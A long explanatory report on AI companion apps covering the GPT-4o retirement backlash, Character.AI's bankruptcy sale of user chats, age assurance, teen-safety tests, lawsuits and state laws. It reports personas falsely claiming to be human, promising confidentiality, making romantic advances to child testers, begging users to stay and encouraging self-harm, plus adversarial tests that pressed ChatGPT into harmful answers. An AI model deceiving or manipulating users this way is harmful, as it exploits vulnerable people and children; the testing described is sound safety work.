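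All these posts come from people who cared enough to protest, so 27% is not the share of ChatGPT's users who were attached to GPT-4o. But people protested for different reasons, so a company can't treat such a backlash as one complaint. For example, a translator who needs the old model for another month to finish a contract wants something different from a widow who says good night to it.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions. Immediately after the disruptions, Reddit posts contained more expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts. Several of these reactions were worse when companies gave users less support through the change. This correlation may not be causal, because a company that gives no support may also make more drastic changes.

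### When a safety change hurts people

Some of these changes were meant to protect users. Luka's restriction may have relieved the Replika users who had complained of sexual harassment, but it also took erotic role-play away from adults who had chosen it.

The dilemma is worst for dependent users. If Ruth can no longer make a decision without her companion, she has the most to gain from a model that encourages her to think for herself. She will probably also be the most upset when that model arrives. *Identity Continuity* and the Replika research both suggest this is because she may experience its healthier replies as the disappearance of someone she knew.

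Users' distress at a change to their companion is real and counts, but it bears mainly on how a company makes the change rather than whether to make it. If distress could block a safety change, the companies that had made their users most dependent would be the hardest to reform. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to be emotionally responsive can lead users to oppose its retirement.

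How fast a company should act depends on the danger. If a companion encourages suicidal users to die, the company should stop this behavior the same day, even if thousands of other users find the new replies cold. If the companion flirts too readily, the company can first make it stop when a user refuses, while still allowing flirting with adults who want it. Luka could have done this in 2023 for adults whose age it had verified, but a blanket ban was quicker to build, and the regulator had given Luka only 20 days to comply.

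Companies may also be able to make a model safer without changing what users value. Protesters called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes that the difference was a loss of empathy. If that is right, users may have been reacting to tone, phrasing or new limits. A company could test this before release by letting volunteers try the safer model with their companion's persona and memories, then asking whether it still seems like the same companion.

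### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Several families had already sued it over harm to their children. The company said that the service would close if nobody made a suitable offer to keep it running, which meant that users could lose thousands of personas at once.

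The company held an auction on 1 December and announced the results the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney bid $20 million and won certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Together, the bids came to about a twentieth of the company's 2023 valuation.

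Neither sale is final. The bankruptcy court in Delaware is due to consider them on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

For attached users, the sale is better news than a closure, because the buyer says it will keep the service running. But the sale includes users' chats, and the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to stop the auction of those chats. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. The records include IP addresses, which can help identify a user, and risk scores the company gave to users it flagged.

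The attorneys general also distrusted the buyer. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, a day before Character.AI chose it as lead bidder. The company disclosed only afterwards that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing it. The attorneys general said the deal would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

The contract signed on 16 November, when the bid was $10 million, supports much of this complaint. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court order letting the chats move without further consent from users. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and age checks ended when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for afterwards.

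Character.AI replies that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says the records are moving so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that Smirks and Pangs is committed to high standards of safety and privacy. Users may have no way to enforce a commitment made in an announcement, so it is much weaker than one in the court's order.

The company also says that no accounts or data of under-18 users will go to the buyer. This is a real concession, but it may not cover all children's data. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the figure of 2.1 million refers to accounts that declared an age under 18. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would not be counted. Someone who joined at 15 and has since turned 18 may have an adult account that contains conversations from before they turned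 18. The court could require the company to search for both kinds of account.

Removing accounts would also leave the AI models unchanged. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the company may have built its models from data it had no legal right to collect or use, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company did. But a bankrupt company may run out of money to keep the service going during the pause.

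### Why these chats are so sensitive

People tell companions things they might not tell a friend. Replika users in Henriksen and colleagues' study had shared details of their personal lives, mental health and sexual preferences. Character.AI's records include conversations with "therapist" and "physician" personas about self-harm and eating disorders. These records are also extensive, since customers typically spend two hours a day on the service, according to a government filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

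Personas have encouraged this openness with promises they could not keep. The filing quotes a Character.AI chatbot that called itself "a safe, confidential space to share openly" and said it would share nothing without the user's permission. According to Jones, a persona posing as a therapist told testers that whatever they said "stays just between you and me". But the company controls the database, and its privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if it sold the business.

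Taking names out of the chats would not make them anonymous. Suppose a user never gives her name but mentions that she is a nurse, that she has young twins and that she lives in a particular town of 20,000 people. If one resident in 100 is a nurse and one in 200 has young twins, and the two are unrelated, the number of people who fit is about

20,000 × 1/100 × 1/200 = 1

Three years of conversation would contain hundreds of such details. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that AI also makes it easier to infer sensitive traits that people never stated.

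Role-play logs carry a risk that medical records don't, because a reader may mistake fiction for fact. If a man spends a month playing a murderer in a crime story, his chat logs may contain detailed confessions. An employer, insurer or jealous spouse who saw a few lines might not realise that he made them up.

### What a privacy ombudsman does

In an American bankruptcy, a consumer privacy ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect customers' personal information. The states and the part of the U.S. Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies both asked for one in this case. *Keeping Kids Safe*, a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026), reports that the court agreed and that Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist, became the ombudsman.

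The ombudsman's main task is to compare the sale with what the company told its users and with the law. That is difficult here. The Justice Department called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July 2026, while it was already looking for a buyer. The department wanted the company to produce the earlier versions and show how it had told users about the changes. If someone signed up under a policy that didn't mention a sale, a line added three years later is weak evidence that she agreed to one.

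An ombudsman can recommend conditions, but only the judge can impose them or block the transfer. Thompson also had little time. Oregon announced the appointment on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction and 19 days before the hearing.

### Notice and gradual change

The simplest protection is to warn users before a change. A month's notice would give Ruth time to save her favourite conversations, arrange to see her sister more often and say goodbye. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) lists notice periods and the pace of retirement among the subjects it identified in tens of thousands of posts about GPT-4o. Some users may find the wait painful. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week. Even so, a warning is probably better than opening the app one morning to find the companion changed.

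A company can also phase in a change, for example by letting adults switch between the old and new models for three months. It should tell users that it is doing this, because if it altered the companion a little each week without telling them, they might notice something was wrong and blame themselves. Running two models costs more, and a bankrupt company may not be able to afford it. Companies could set aside money for an orderly closure while they are still solvent, much as travel firms in some countries must protect customers' deposits.

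None of the research described here randomly assigned users to a gradual or a sudden change. A company that has to retire a model anyway could easily run that experiment and measure users' distress both on the day and some weeks later.

### Taking a companion elsewhere

Character.AI lets users download their data, but that may not be enough to save the companion, because a transcript of past conversations can't produce new replies. To recreate the companion on another service, Ruth would also need its persona instructions and stored memories in a form that the other service could read. Even then, a different model would write the replies. Some people might find the result close enough, while others might find it unsettling.

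Companies have reasons to refuse to export a companion. Someone else may own the rights to a persona based on a film character, and a company may regard its own persona instructions as a trade secret. Neither reason applies to the facts Ruth supplied about herself, so she should at least be able to take those. Easy export would also make it easier for unhappy customers to leave, who may stay now because leaving means losing the companion.

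Export can't help with every kind of loss. A company that has withdrawn a model because it fed people's delusions should not help those people rebuild it. And a file that can restore a companion may make it harder for someone who is trying to give it up.

### Deletion and limits on sale

Character.AI users who are worried about the sale can delete their accounts before it goes through. But this forces an attached user to destroy her companion to protect her privacy. A better tool would let Ruth erase the conversations about her divorce and keep the persona with a short list of memories she has approved. Companies should also admit that deletion does not remove what a model has already learned from a chat, and that a right to delete does little to protect users if a buyer can ignore it.

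Saubestre thinks that, at the very least, customers should have to opt in before a company sells their data. The usual objection is that many people never answer such requests. Their chats would not go to the buyer, so the business would sell for less and its creditors would recover less. Some of these people might also return a month later to find their companion gone.

A court could meet most of this objection by treating storage and use separately. It could let the buyer keep the records of users who haven't replied, locked and unread, for perhaps six months. Anyone who returned in that time could agree to the transfer and carry on, and the buyer would delete the remaining records when the period ended. If a user agreed, the buyer could use their chats to run the companion, but not to target advertising or train other products, and it couldn't resell them. The creditors would lose whatever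 those other uses were worth, but users never agreed to those uses when they confided in a companion.

The same order should cover safety. The Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026) points out that Character.AI restricted minors' access voluntarily, and that a buyer could lift that restriction.

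## Children, teenagers and age limits

Since November 2025, Character.AI has barred users under 18 from open-ended chat with its personas, though a buyer of the company could lift this restriction. Few people would object to special protection for a nine-year-old, but it is harder to say what a 16-year-old should be free to do. It is also hard to say whether a company can identify 16-year-olds without checking everyone else's age.

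### The argument for different rules

Suppose Isla, who is 14, and her mother each talk to a companion that plays a boyfriend. Self-control is one reason to treat them differently. If the companion begs them to stay, Isla is more likely than her mother to keep talking until two in the morning. General research on adolescence provides good evidence that self-control keeps improving through the teenage years. But the main trials of companions recruited adults, so they can't show whether teenagers find a companion harder to leave than adults do.

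Isla is also still learning how relationships work. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* cites developmental research that describes adolescence as a time when people explore their identity, become more independent and learn to handle frustration and conflict. An AI boyfriend who is always available and never needs an apology gives her little practice at handling either. The claim that companions interfere with this learning is based on users' own accounts, and nobody appears to have followed teenage users into their later relationships.

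Her consent is also weaker than her mother's, because she probably knows less about sex, about what companies do with intimate messages and about how to end something she has started. This is partly a moral and legal judgement. Developmental research can show that understanding grows with age, but not that it becomes sufficient at 18.

Another premise of the argument is that companions take advantage of these weaknesses in minors. Researchers have tested it directly on companions, and it has the strongest support.

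Some adults need protection too. Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after a Meta persona invited him to New York, was 76. Age is a rough guide to vulnerability, but companies can check it more easily than loneliness or confusion.

### What teenagers write about companions

*A Responsive Present*, a September 2026 study by researchers at Drexel University, examines how teenagers describe their relationships with chatbots. The researchers collected 895,600 public posts from 260 Reddit communities and kept those containing terms related to attachment, distress and overuse. They then used GPT-4o-mini to guess which of the remaining posts came from people aged 13 to 17 and to pick out quotations. They sorted the resulting 17,053 quotations, from 3,930 posts, into seven overlapping themes.

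The largest theme, with 1,730 posts, was the harms of dependence, such as guilt, stigma, lost study time and loss of control. Another 1,553 posts described chatbots as an always-available source of comfort. In 801 posts, users complained that personas turned romantic or sexual, or fell into gender stereotypes, against their wishes.

The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the people who wrote them. One user kept using the chatbot instead of revising for exams. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew it wasn't real. A third sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in real life or in a chat. But some users had benefited. One had tried different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people, and another had practised romantic conversations and then told a crush the truth.

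The largest theme covers 44% of the posts, but this doesn't measure how many teenage users are harmed by dependence. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, and told the model to favour quotations about dependence and difficulty stopping. The model also inferred which writers were teenagers. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of its teenager labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts that should have had one.

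The study did not compare teenagers with adults either. Adults also feel guilty about neglecting a companion, so these posts can't show that teenagers are more easily harmed. The researchers recommend following adolescents of verified age over time, which could help show whether they are.

### Adults posing as children

The main test of how Character.AI treated minors took place before the ban. ParentsTogether Action, an American parents' campaign group, ran it with Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. ParentsTogether Action's report, *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), covers 50 hours of conversation between 50 personas and adults posing as children.

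The researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and chose ten popular personas that might appeal to each. They talked to every persona for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five minutes. They then had longer conversations with only the 26 personas that contributed ideas and asked questions. In all, they counted 669 harmful replies, or about one every four and a half minutes.

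| Kind of harm | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | A 34-year-old teacher persona confesses romantic feelings to a 12-year-old |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | A dermatologist persona tells a 13-year-old that it is a real human |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A persona suggests staging a fake kidnapping |
| Mental health risks | 58 | A *Star Wars* persona tells a 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she isn't taking her antidepressants |
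| Racism and hate speech | 44 | A persona responds sympathetically to racist ideas |

This is good evidence that Character.AI's protections for minors were failing in 2025. The accounts were registered as children's, their users also gave children's ages in the chat, and the company had already introduced filters for under-18s in December 2024.

The test can't show how often an ordinary child would receive such replies. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves, and they spent the most time with the liveliest personas. They counted replies rather than conversations, so one bad conversation could add many to the total. They also used no adult accounts for comparison. Adults can find these conversations hard to leave too, as all the adults who ran the test felt some compulsion to keep talking longer than they had intended.

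All the grooming conversations involved adult personas. A reliable block on romantic and sexual replies to minors, which Character.AI's filters had not provided, would therefore have removed the largest category of harm without ending chat altogether.

### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company first limited under-18s to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. Several families had already sued the company, including Sewell Setzer's mother.

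SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025) reports that the ban will affect about 10% of the company's 20 million users. The company explained that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", a concern that better filters would not resolve.

Character.AI judged users' ages with its own software and outside services such as Persona, an identity-checking firm. According to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*, the company estimated age from the type of character a user chose to chat with. This could mistake an adult who likes teenage characters for a minor, or miss a teenager who prefers adult characters. TechBriefly's *character ai to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) explains that the company could ask for a face scan or government identity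 document if these methods did not establish a user's age.

The company offered minors ways to make videos, stories and streams with its characters instead of chatting with them. Minors could also generate images and reread their old conversations, but they could no longer tell a character about their day and get an answer.

Little is known about the ban's effect, and Character.AI does not appear to have published how many minors its checks caught or missed. Before the ban, testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* easily got round age gates and Character.AI's restrictions for teenagers. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a fake age, but it was describing a time when the company asked only for a date of birth. State attorneys general still considered the matter unsettled in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)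 reports that they told the court any sale must address age checks and child safety.

The ban gave researchers a rare chance to study how companions affect teenagers. It cut off 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds on a known date, so a study could have compared how sleep, mood and time with friends changed in the two groups. Evasion would have made the comparison less accurate, but it would still have been more informative than another survey of people who chose to use companions.

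### Meta's withdrawal

Nolan reports that Meta began by announcing parental controls in October 2025, which would let parents switch off its AI characters for their children or read summaries of what the children talked about. Reuters had reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told Nolan's magazine, *Fortune*, that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them.

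In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version. The suspension also covered people who said they were adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. Teenagers kept access to Meta's general assistant, so they could still confide in a chatbot.

### The Italian case against Replika

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked Replika there. The order also led Luka to remove erotic role-play worldwide.

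The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), its final decision in the case, sets out the reasons. Luka said Replika was for adults, but asked new users only for their name, email address and gender. The app had no way to block users who said they were minors, so they might see sexual content. Luka had also failed to identify a legal basis for each use of people's data, and its privacy policy was unclear and available only in English.

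In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the block on six conditions. Luka had to:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy
- put an age gate on every registration page
- make users it had turned away wait before they could enter a different date of birth
- let users easily see, correct or delete their data
- submit a plan for keeping out under-18s
- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies

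Luka's answers show how weak an age gate can be. A child who admitted to being under 18 would have to wait 24 hours before trying another date of birth. Luka enforced the wait through the child's account and a browser cookie, so the child could probably avoid it by using a second email address and a different browser. If a user later mentioned being 15, the software would ask for a date of birth again, and the child could enter a false one.

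The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 for how Replika worked on 2 February 2023, and announced the decision that May. According to the Garante's press release, *AI*, the age check in use by 2025 was still deficient in several respects. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained Replika's model.

The release describes an appeal against the fine as pending, and no result appears to be public. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that, in a similar case, a court in Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI in March 2026. The court had not yet published its reasons, and its ruling doesn't decide Luka's appeal. Whatever happens to the fine, the 2023 block has already led Luka to introduce age checks.

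### How age assurance works

Age assurance is any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. Social media companies adopted it first, and Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, report that AI companies are now following them. The main methods differ in how easily a child can beat them and how much they reveal about everyone else:

- **Declaration:** The user enters a date of birth. This reveals little, but anyone can lie.
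- **Inference:** Software estimates age from behaviour, such as the user's choice of characters or mentions of homework. It asks the user for nothing, but it has to analyse private conversations.
- **Face estimation:** Software guesses age from a selfie. It doesn't need a name, but it is unreliable for people close to 18.
- **Documents:** The user uploads an identity document, often with a selfie to match. This is the most accurate method, but it can link a real name to intimate chats, and some adults have no suitable document.
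- **Payment cards:** Luka counted card details for its paid version as an extra age check. A child can borrow a parent's card.
- **Device flags:** A parent marks a phone as a child's, and apps on it read the mark. This works only if the parent sets it up and the child doesn't use another device.

Even an accurate check makes a great many mistakes on a large service. As an illustration, suppose that a service has 21 million accounts, of which 2.1 million belong to minors, and that its check is right 95% of the time for both groups:

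minors missed = 0.05 × 2.1 million = 105,000

adults wrongly flagged = 0.05 × 18.9 million = 945,000

The check would correctly flag 1,995,000 minors, so about one in three flagged accounts would belong to an adult. If the service then required an identity document, nearly a million adults would have to provide one or lose access.

These account numbers are similar to Character.AI's in the United States, but the 2.1 million minors there had said they were minors, so the company needs a check only to find children who claimed to be adults. If 500,000 of the other 18.9 million accounts belonged to such children, the same check would find 475,000 of them and wrongly flag 920,000 adults, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

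In practice the errors cluster around the age limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face estimation in 2024. On a large set of visa photographs, the best program's guesses were wrong by an average of 3.1 years. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large at every age, their standard deviation is about 3.9 years. The chance that a 16-year-old appears to be at least 18 is then:

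P(Z > 2/3.9) ≈ 0.30

where Z is a standard normal variable. A company could instead require everyone who looks under 25 to show a document. Only about 1% of 16-year-olds would then pass on their looks, but 78% of 22-year-olds would have to show one. Newer programs may do better, and errors may be smaller for teenagers than for the whole population. But any limit that stops more children will also stop more young adults.

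### A ban, a safer version or parental controls

A ban on open-ended chat is the easiest of these options to understand and test, because an outsider only has to check whether a child's account can send a message. It also addresses harms that develop gradually, such as dependence, which a filter that checks each reply separately would miss.

Bans also take away something some teenagers value. One user in the Drexel study said an app had helped them manage their mental health, and that they had lost access to it because they were still a minor. Others supported limits on sexual content but thought it wrong to also remove comfort and creative writing. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called its ban a "good first step". But Jain told Nolan that the company had not addressed how a sudden loss might affect young users who had become dependent, or changed the features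 that make people of any age dependent.

Teenagers may also move to a less careful app. A 15-year-old whom Character.AI locks out can download another companion app in a minute, perhaps one with no filters or crisis protocol. Nobody appears to have measured how many have done this. The risk is a good reason to apply the same rules to every company, but it does little to excuse a company whose own product is unsafe.

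Age checks can drive people away too. Another user in the Drexel study stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan, fearing hackers or being identified. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Alex Ambrose opposes both bans and universal age checks. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include technology companies. Ambrose would rather have parents flag a child's device once, so that chatbots don't need to collect more personal information. That is a sensible protection for a ten-year-old whose parents set up her phone, but it does much less for a 16-year-old who bought his own.

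Ambrose also favours parental controls, because families differ and parents know their own children. But these controls can fail when they depend on the child's cooperation. In 2025 Character.AI could send parents a weekly report on how long their child spent with each persona, but only if the child added the parent's email address, so the children with the most to hide were the least likely to turn it on. ParentsTogether Action also found that the option wasn't part of setting up an account.

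Alerts to parents are also unreliable. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an October 2026 test by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group. The group linked four ChatGPT accounts for supposed 13-year-olds to parents' accounts, then asked about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Two parents got a warning within 15 minutes, but the other two got nothing in at least five days. The accounts had been linked for at least a day, so the three-hour delay that OpenAI blamed for missing alerts in an earlier test can't explain the missing warnings.

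The same test's results are discouraging for efforts to make chatbots safer for teenagers. OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17 that August, with stronger protections around self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). The campaigners judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers harmful (41%). After they pressed for up to 20 minutes on the questions it had answered safely, the total rose to 98 (82%). OpenAI objected that the method isn't applied consistently across AI products. The questions were also deliberately hard, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

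A safer version is still the best long-term aim, because it could keep the practice conversations and creative writing that some teenagers value. It would leave out romance, sexual content and any suggestion that the companion suffers when the user leaves. A company could make this version the default and ask for proof of age only from people who want adult features. In the illustration, the 945,000 adults could keep chatting without showing a document unless they wanted romance. A child who lied about her age would still get the safer version unless she got past the stricter check.

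The safer version has to work before minors can use it. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics, told Huamani and Ortutay that the mistake with social media was to release it and only then find out whether it did harm. Character.AI's filters failed badly in 2025, so its ban was justified even without proof that open-ended chat harms most teenagers. Outsiders should repeat the ParentsTogether test on the new version before Character.AI or its buyer readmits minors. They should include adult accounts for comparison and long conversations that could reveal pressure to stay. The company could then start with 16- and 17-year-olds, who have the most to gain from independence and are closest to the age at which the limit ends.

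## What laws and courts require

If an AI companion harms someone, the victim, their family or a state can sue the company for money or for a court order to change the product. Lawmakers can also impose duties on companies, such as keeping a crisis protocol. A company that neglects these duties breaks the law even if nobody has been hurt.

A family may be able to sue under existing law, but the case can take years, and they may have to prove that the companion contributed to one person's death. Laws that set companies' duties in advance protect every user at once, but lawmakers have to guess which features are dangerous and describe them clearly enough for companies to comply.

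### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Her case and similar ones included claims of negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). To win on negligence, Garcia would have had to show that the companies failed to take reasonable care. She also argued for strict liability, which depends only on whether a product was defective and caused the harm, however careful the company was.

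In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway denied most of the companies' request to dismiss the case. They had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers a chatbot's output much as it covers films and video games. Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She left open whether the output is protected, and the companies could have raised the argument again later.

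Conway also had to decide whether the app is a product. Strict liability traditionally covers things like ladders and cars, and someone who acts on a bad idea in a novel can't usually sue the publisher for selling a defective book. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not for her claims about ideas or expression within it.

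That line is hard to draw for a companion. Suppose a company trains its model to prolong conversations, and the companion sends a boy messages begging him to stay. The training is a design choice, like the choice of brakes for a car, but it affects the boy only through the companion's words. The ruling doesn't settle whether this is a design defect, but it seems better to treat it as one, because the company chose what to reward in training, without anyone writing the messages themselves.

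Google also remained a defendant in the case. Nolan reports that the families' lawyers blamed it because Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

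The settlement spared Garcia a trial she might have lost. It also meant no court decided whether the app was defective, whether it contributed to Setzer's death or whether Google shared responsibility. Other families can cite the May 2025 ruling, but it only allowed the case to proceed, and other courts don't have to follow it.

Some scholars would prefer that courts not apply strict liability. JURIST quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that it could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. Courts hear about the person a system hurt but seldom about the people it helped, such as the Replika users who said the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. This is a fair objection to making companies pay for every harm, but it has less force against negligence claims, because a court can consider a product's benefits when deciding whether a precaution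 was reasonable.

### Suits by states

A state can win a consumer-protection suit by showing that a company misled its customers about safety, which may be easier than proving what caused a death. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm, and Pennsylvania followed in May.

On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and large passages of their complaints are identical, but each state filed in its own courts. The main charge is that OpenAI claimed, particularly to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. They present ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation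 of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

Florida had brought a similar case in June, so nine state courts may now consider much the same claims and rule differently. The states can prove what OpenAI published more easily than what caused a suicide, but they must still show that the statements were misleading. "Safe" is a vague word, and a company that has described its product's limits can argue that nobody should have taken the word to mean "harmless".

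### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could act nationwide. In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked it to investigate Replika. They alleged that advertising by Luka, the app's maker, misled vulnerable people and that the app's design encouraged emotional dependence.

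In September 2025 the FTC opened its own inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their chatbots, make money from them and limit harm to children. Luka was not one of the seven. The agency used its power to study an industry without accusing any company of wrongdoing, so the inquiry may end in a report and no penalty. Neither the complaint nor the inquiry appears to have produced a public finding.

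### Four state laws

New York and California have each passed two laws on AI companions. The texts appear in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a page from CalMatters (2026) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

| Law | In force | Whom it protects | Who can sue under it | What the company may have to pay |
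|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | November 2025 | All users | The attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, SB 1119 | January 2027, but mostly July 2027 | Under-18s | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, or actual damages to a child |
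| New York, 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | The attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |

### Notices and crisis protocols

New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243 both require a crisis protocol that refers suicidal users to a service such as a hotline. New York's law requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts. California's requires companies to publish their protocols and, from July 2027, to report every year how many referrals they made. Neither law sets a standard for how well the protocol must work, so a company could probably comply by showing a hotline number, even though the evidence that such referrals help is weak. The yearly count will also be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that many users are in danger or that the detector is too sensitive.

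New York and California differ on when users must be told that they are talking to a machine. New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if the conversation continues. California's SB 243 requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion was human. That test could leave out someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who was confused after a stroke, because a small label might be enough to keep a reasonable person from being misled. California requires reminders every three hours only for users whom the company knows to be minors.

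The laws also define companions differently. New York's definition covers a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three, so a company might avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions. The definition also excludes software "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that the assistant is exempt.

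California's law instead depends on what a chatbot can do. It covers any system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, with exceptions for customer service, some video games and simple voice assistants. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says this is likely to include some general-purpose chatbots. Including them fits how people behave, since far more people confide in ChatGPT than in Character.AI.

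SB 243 is also the only one of the four laws that guarantees a minimum payment to an injured user. The minimum matters because a court may struggle to put a dollar value on a month of distress.

### California's rules for children

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, requires a company either to determine each user's age or to treat everyone as a child. Eichen and Leong explain that, for apps, the age will mostly come from the phone. Another California law requires operating systems to collect the user's age during account setup and pass an age bracket to apps. This resembles the device flag that Ambrose recommends, and it depends on the person who sets up the account telling the truth. On the web, where there may be no such signal, proposed state rules would allow methods such as facial age estimation and identity documents but not a user's own declaration.

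A company that keeps children out has only to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. If it lets them in, it takes on much more:

- **Risk assessment:** Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, it must assess the risk of physical, financial or severe psychological harm to children, of serious intrusions on their privacy and of unlawful discrimination. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.
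- **Default settings:** Memory of past conversations and push notifications are normally off. Each session lasts at most an hour, and daily use is limited to two hours. Only a parent can change these settings, though there are some exceptions on memory for children aged 16 and 17.
- **Crisis response:** If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It should not alert the parent if that would put the child in serious danger.
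- **Behaviour:** It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from, among other things, claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.
- **Audit:** An independent auditor must check its compliance by January 2029, or before the chatbot's first release if that is later, and then every two years.

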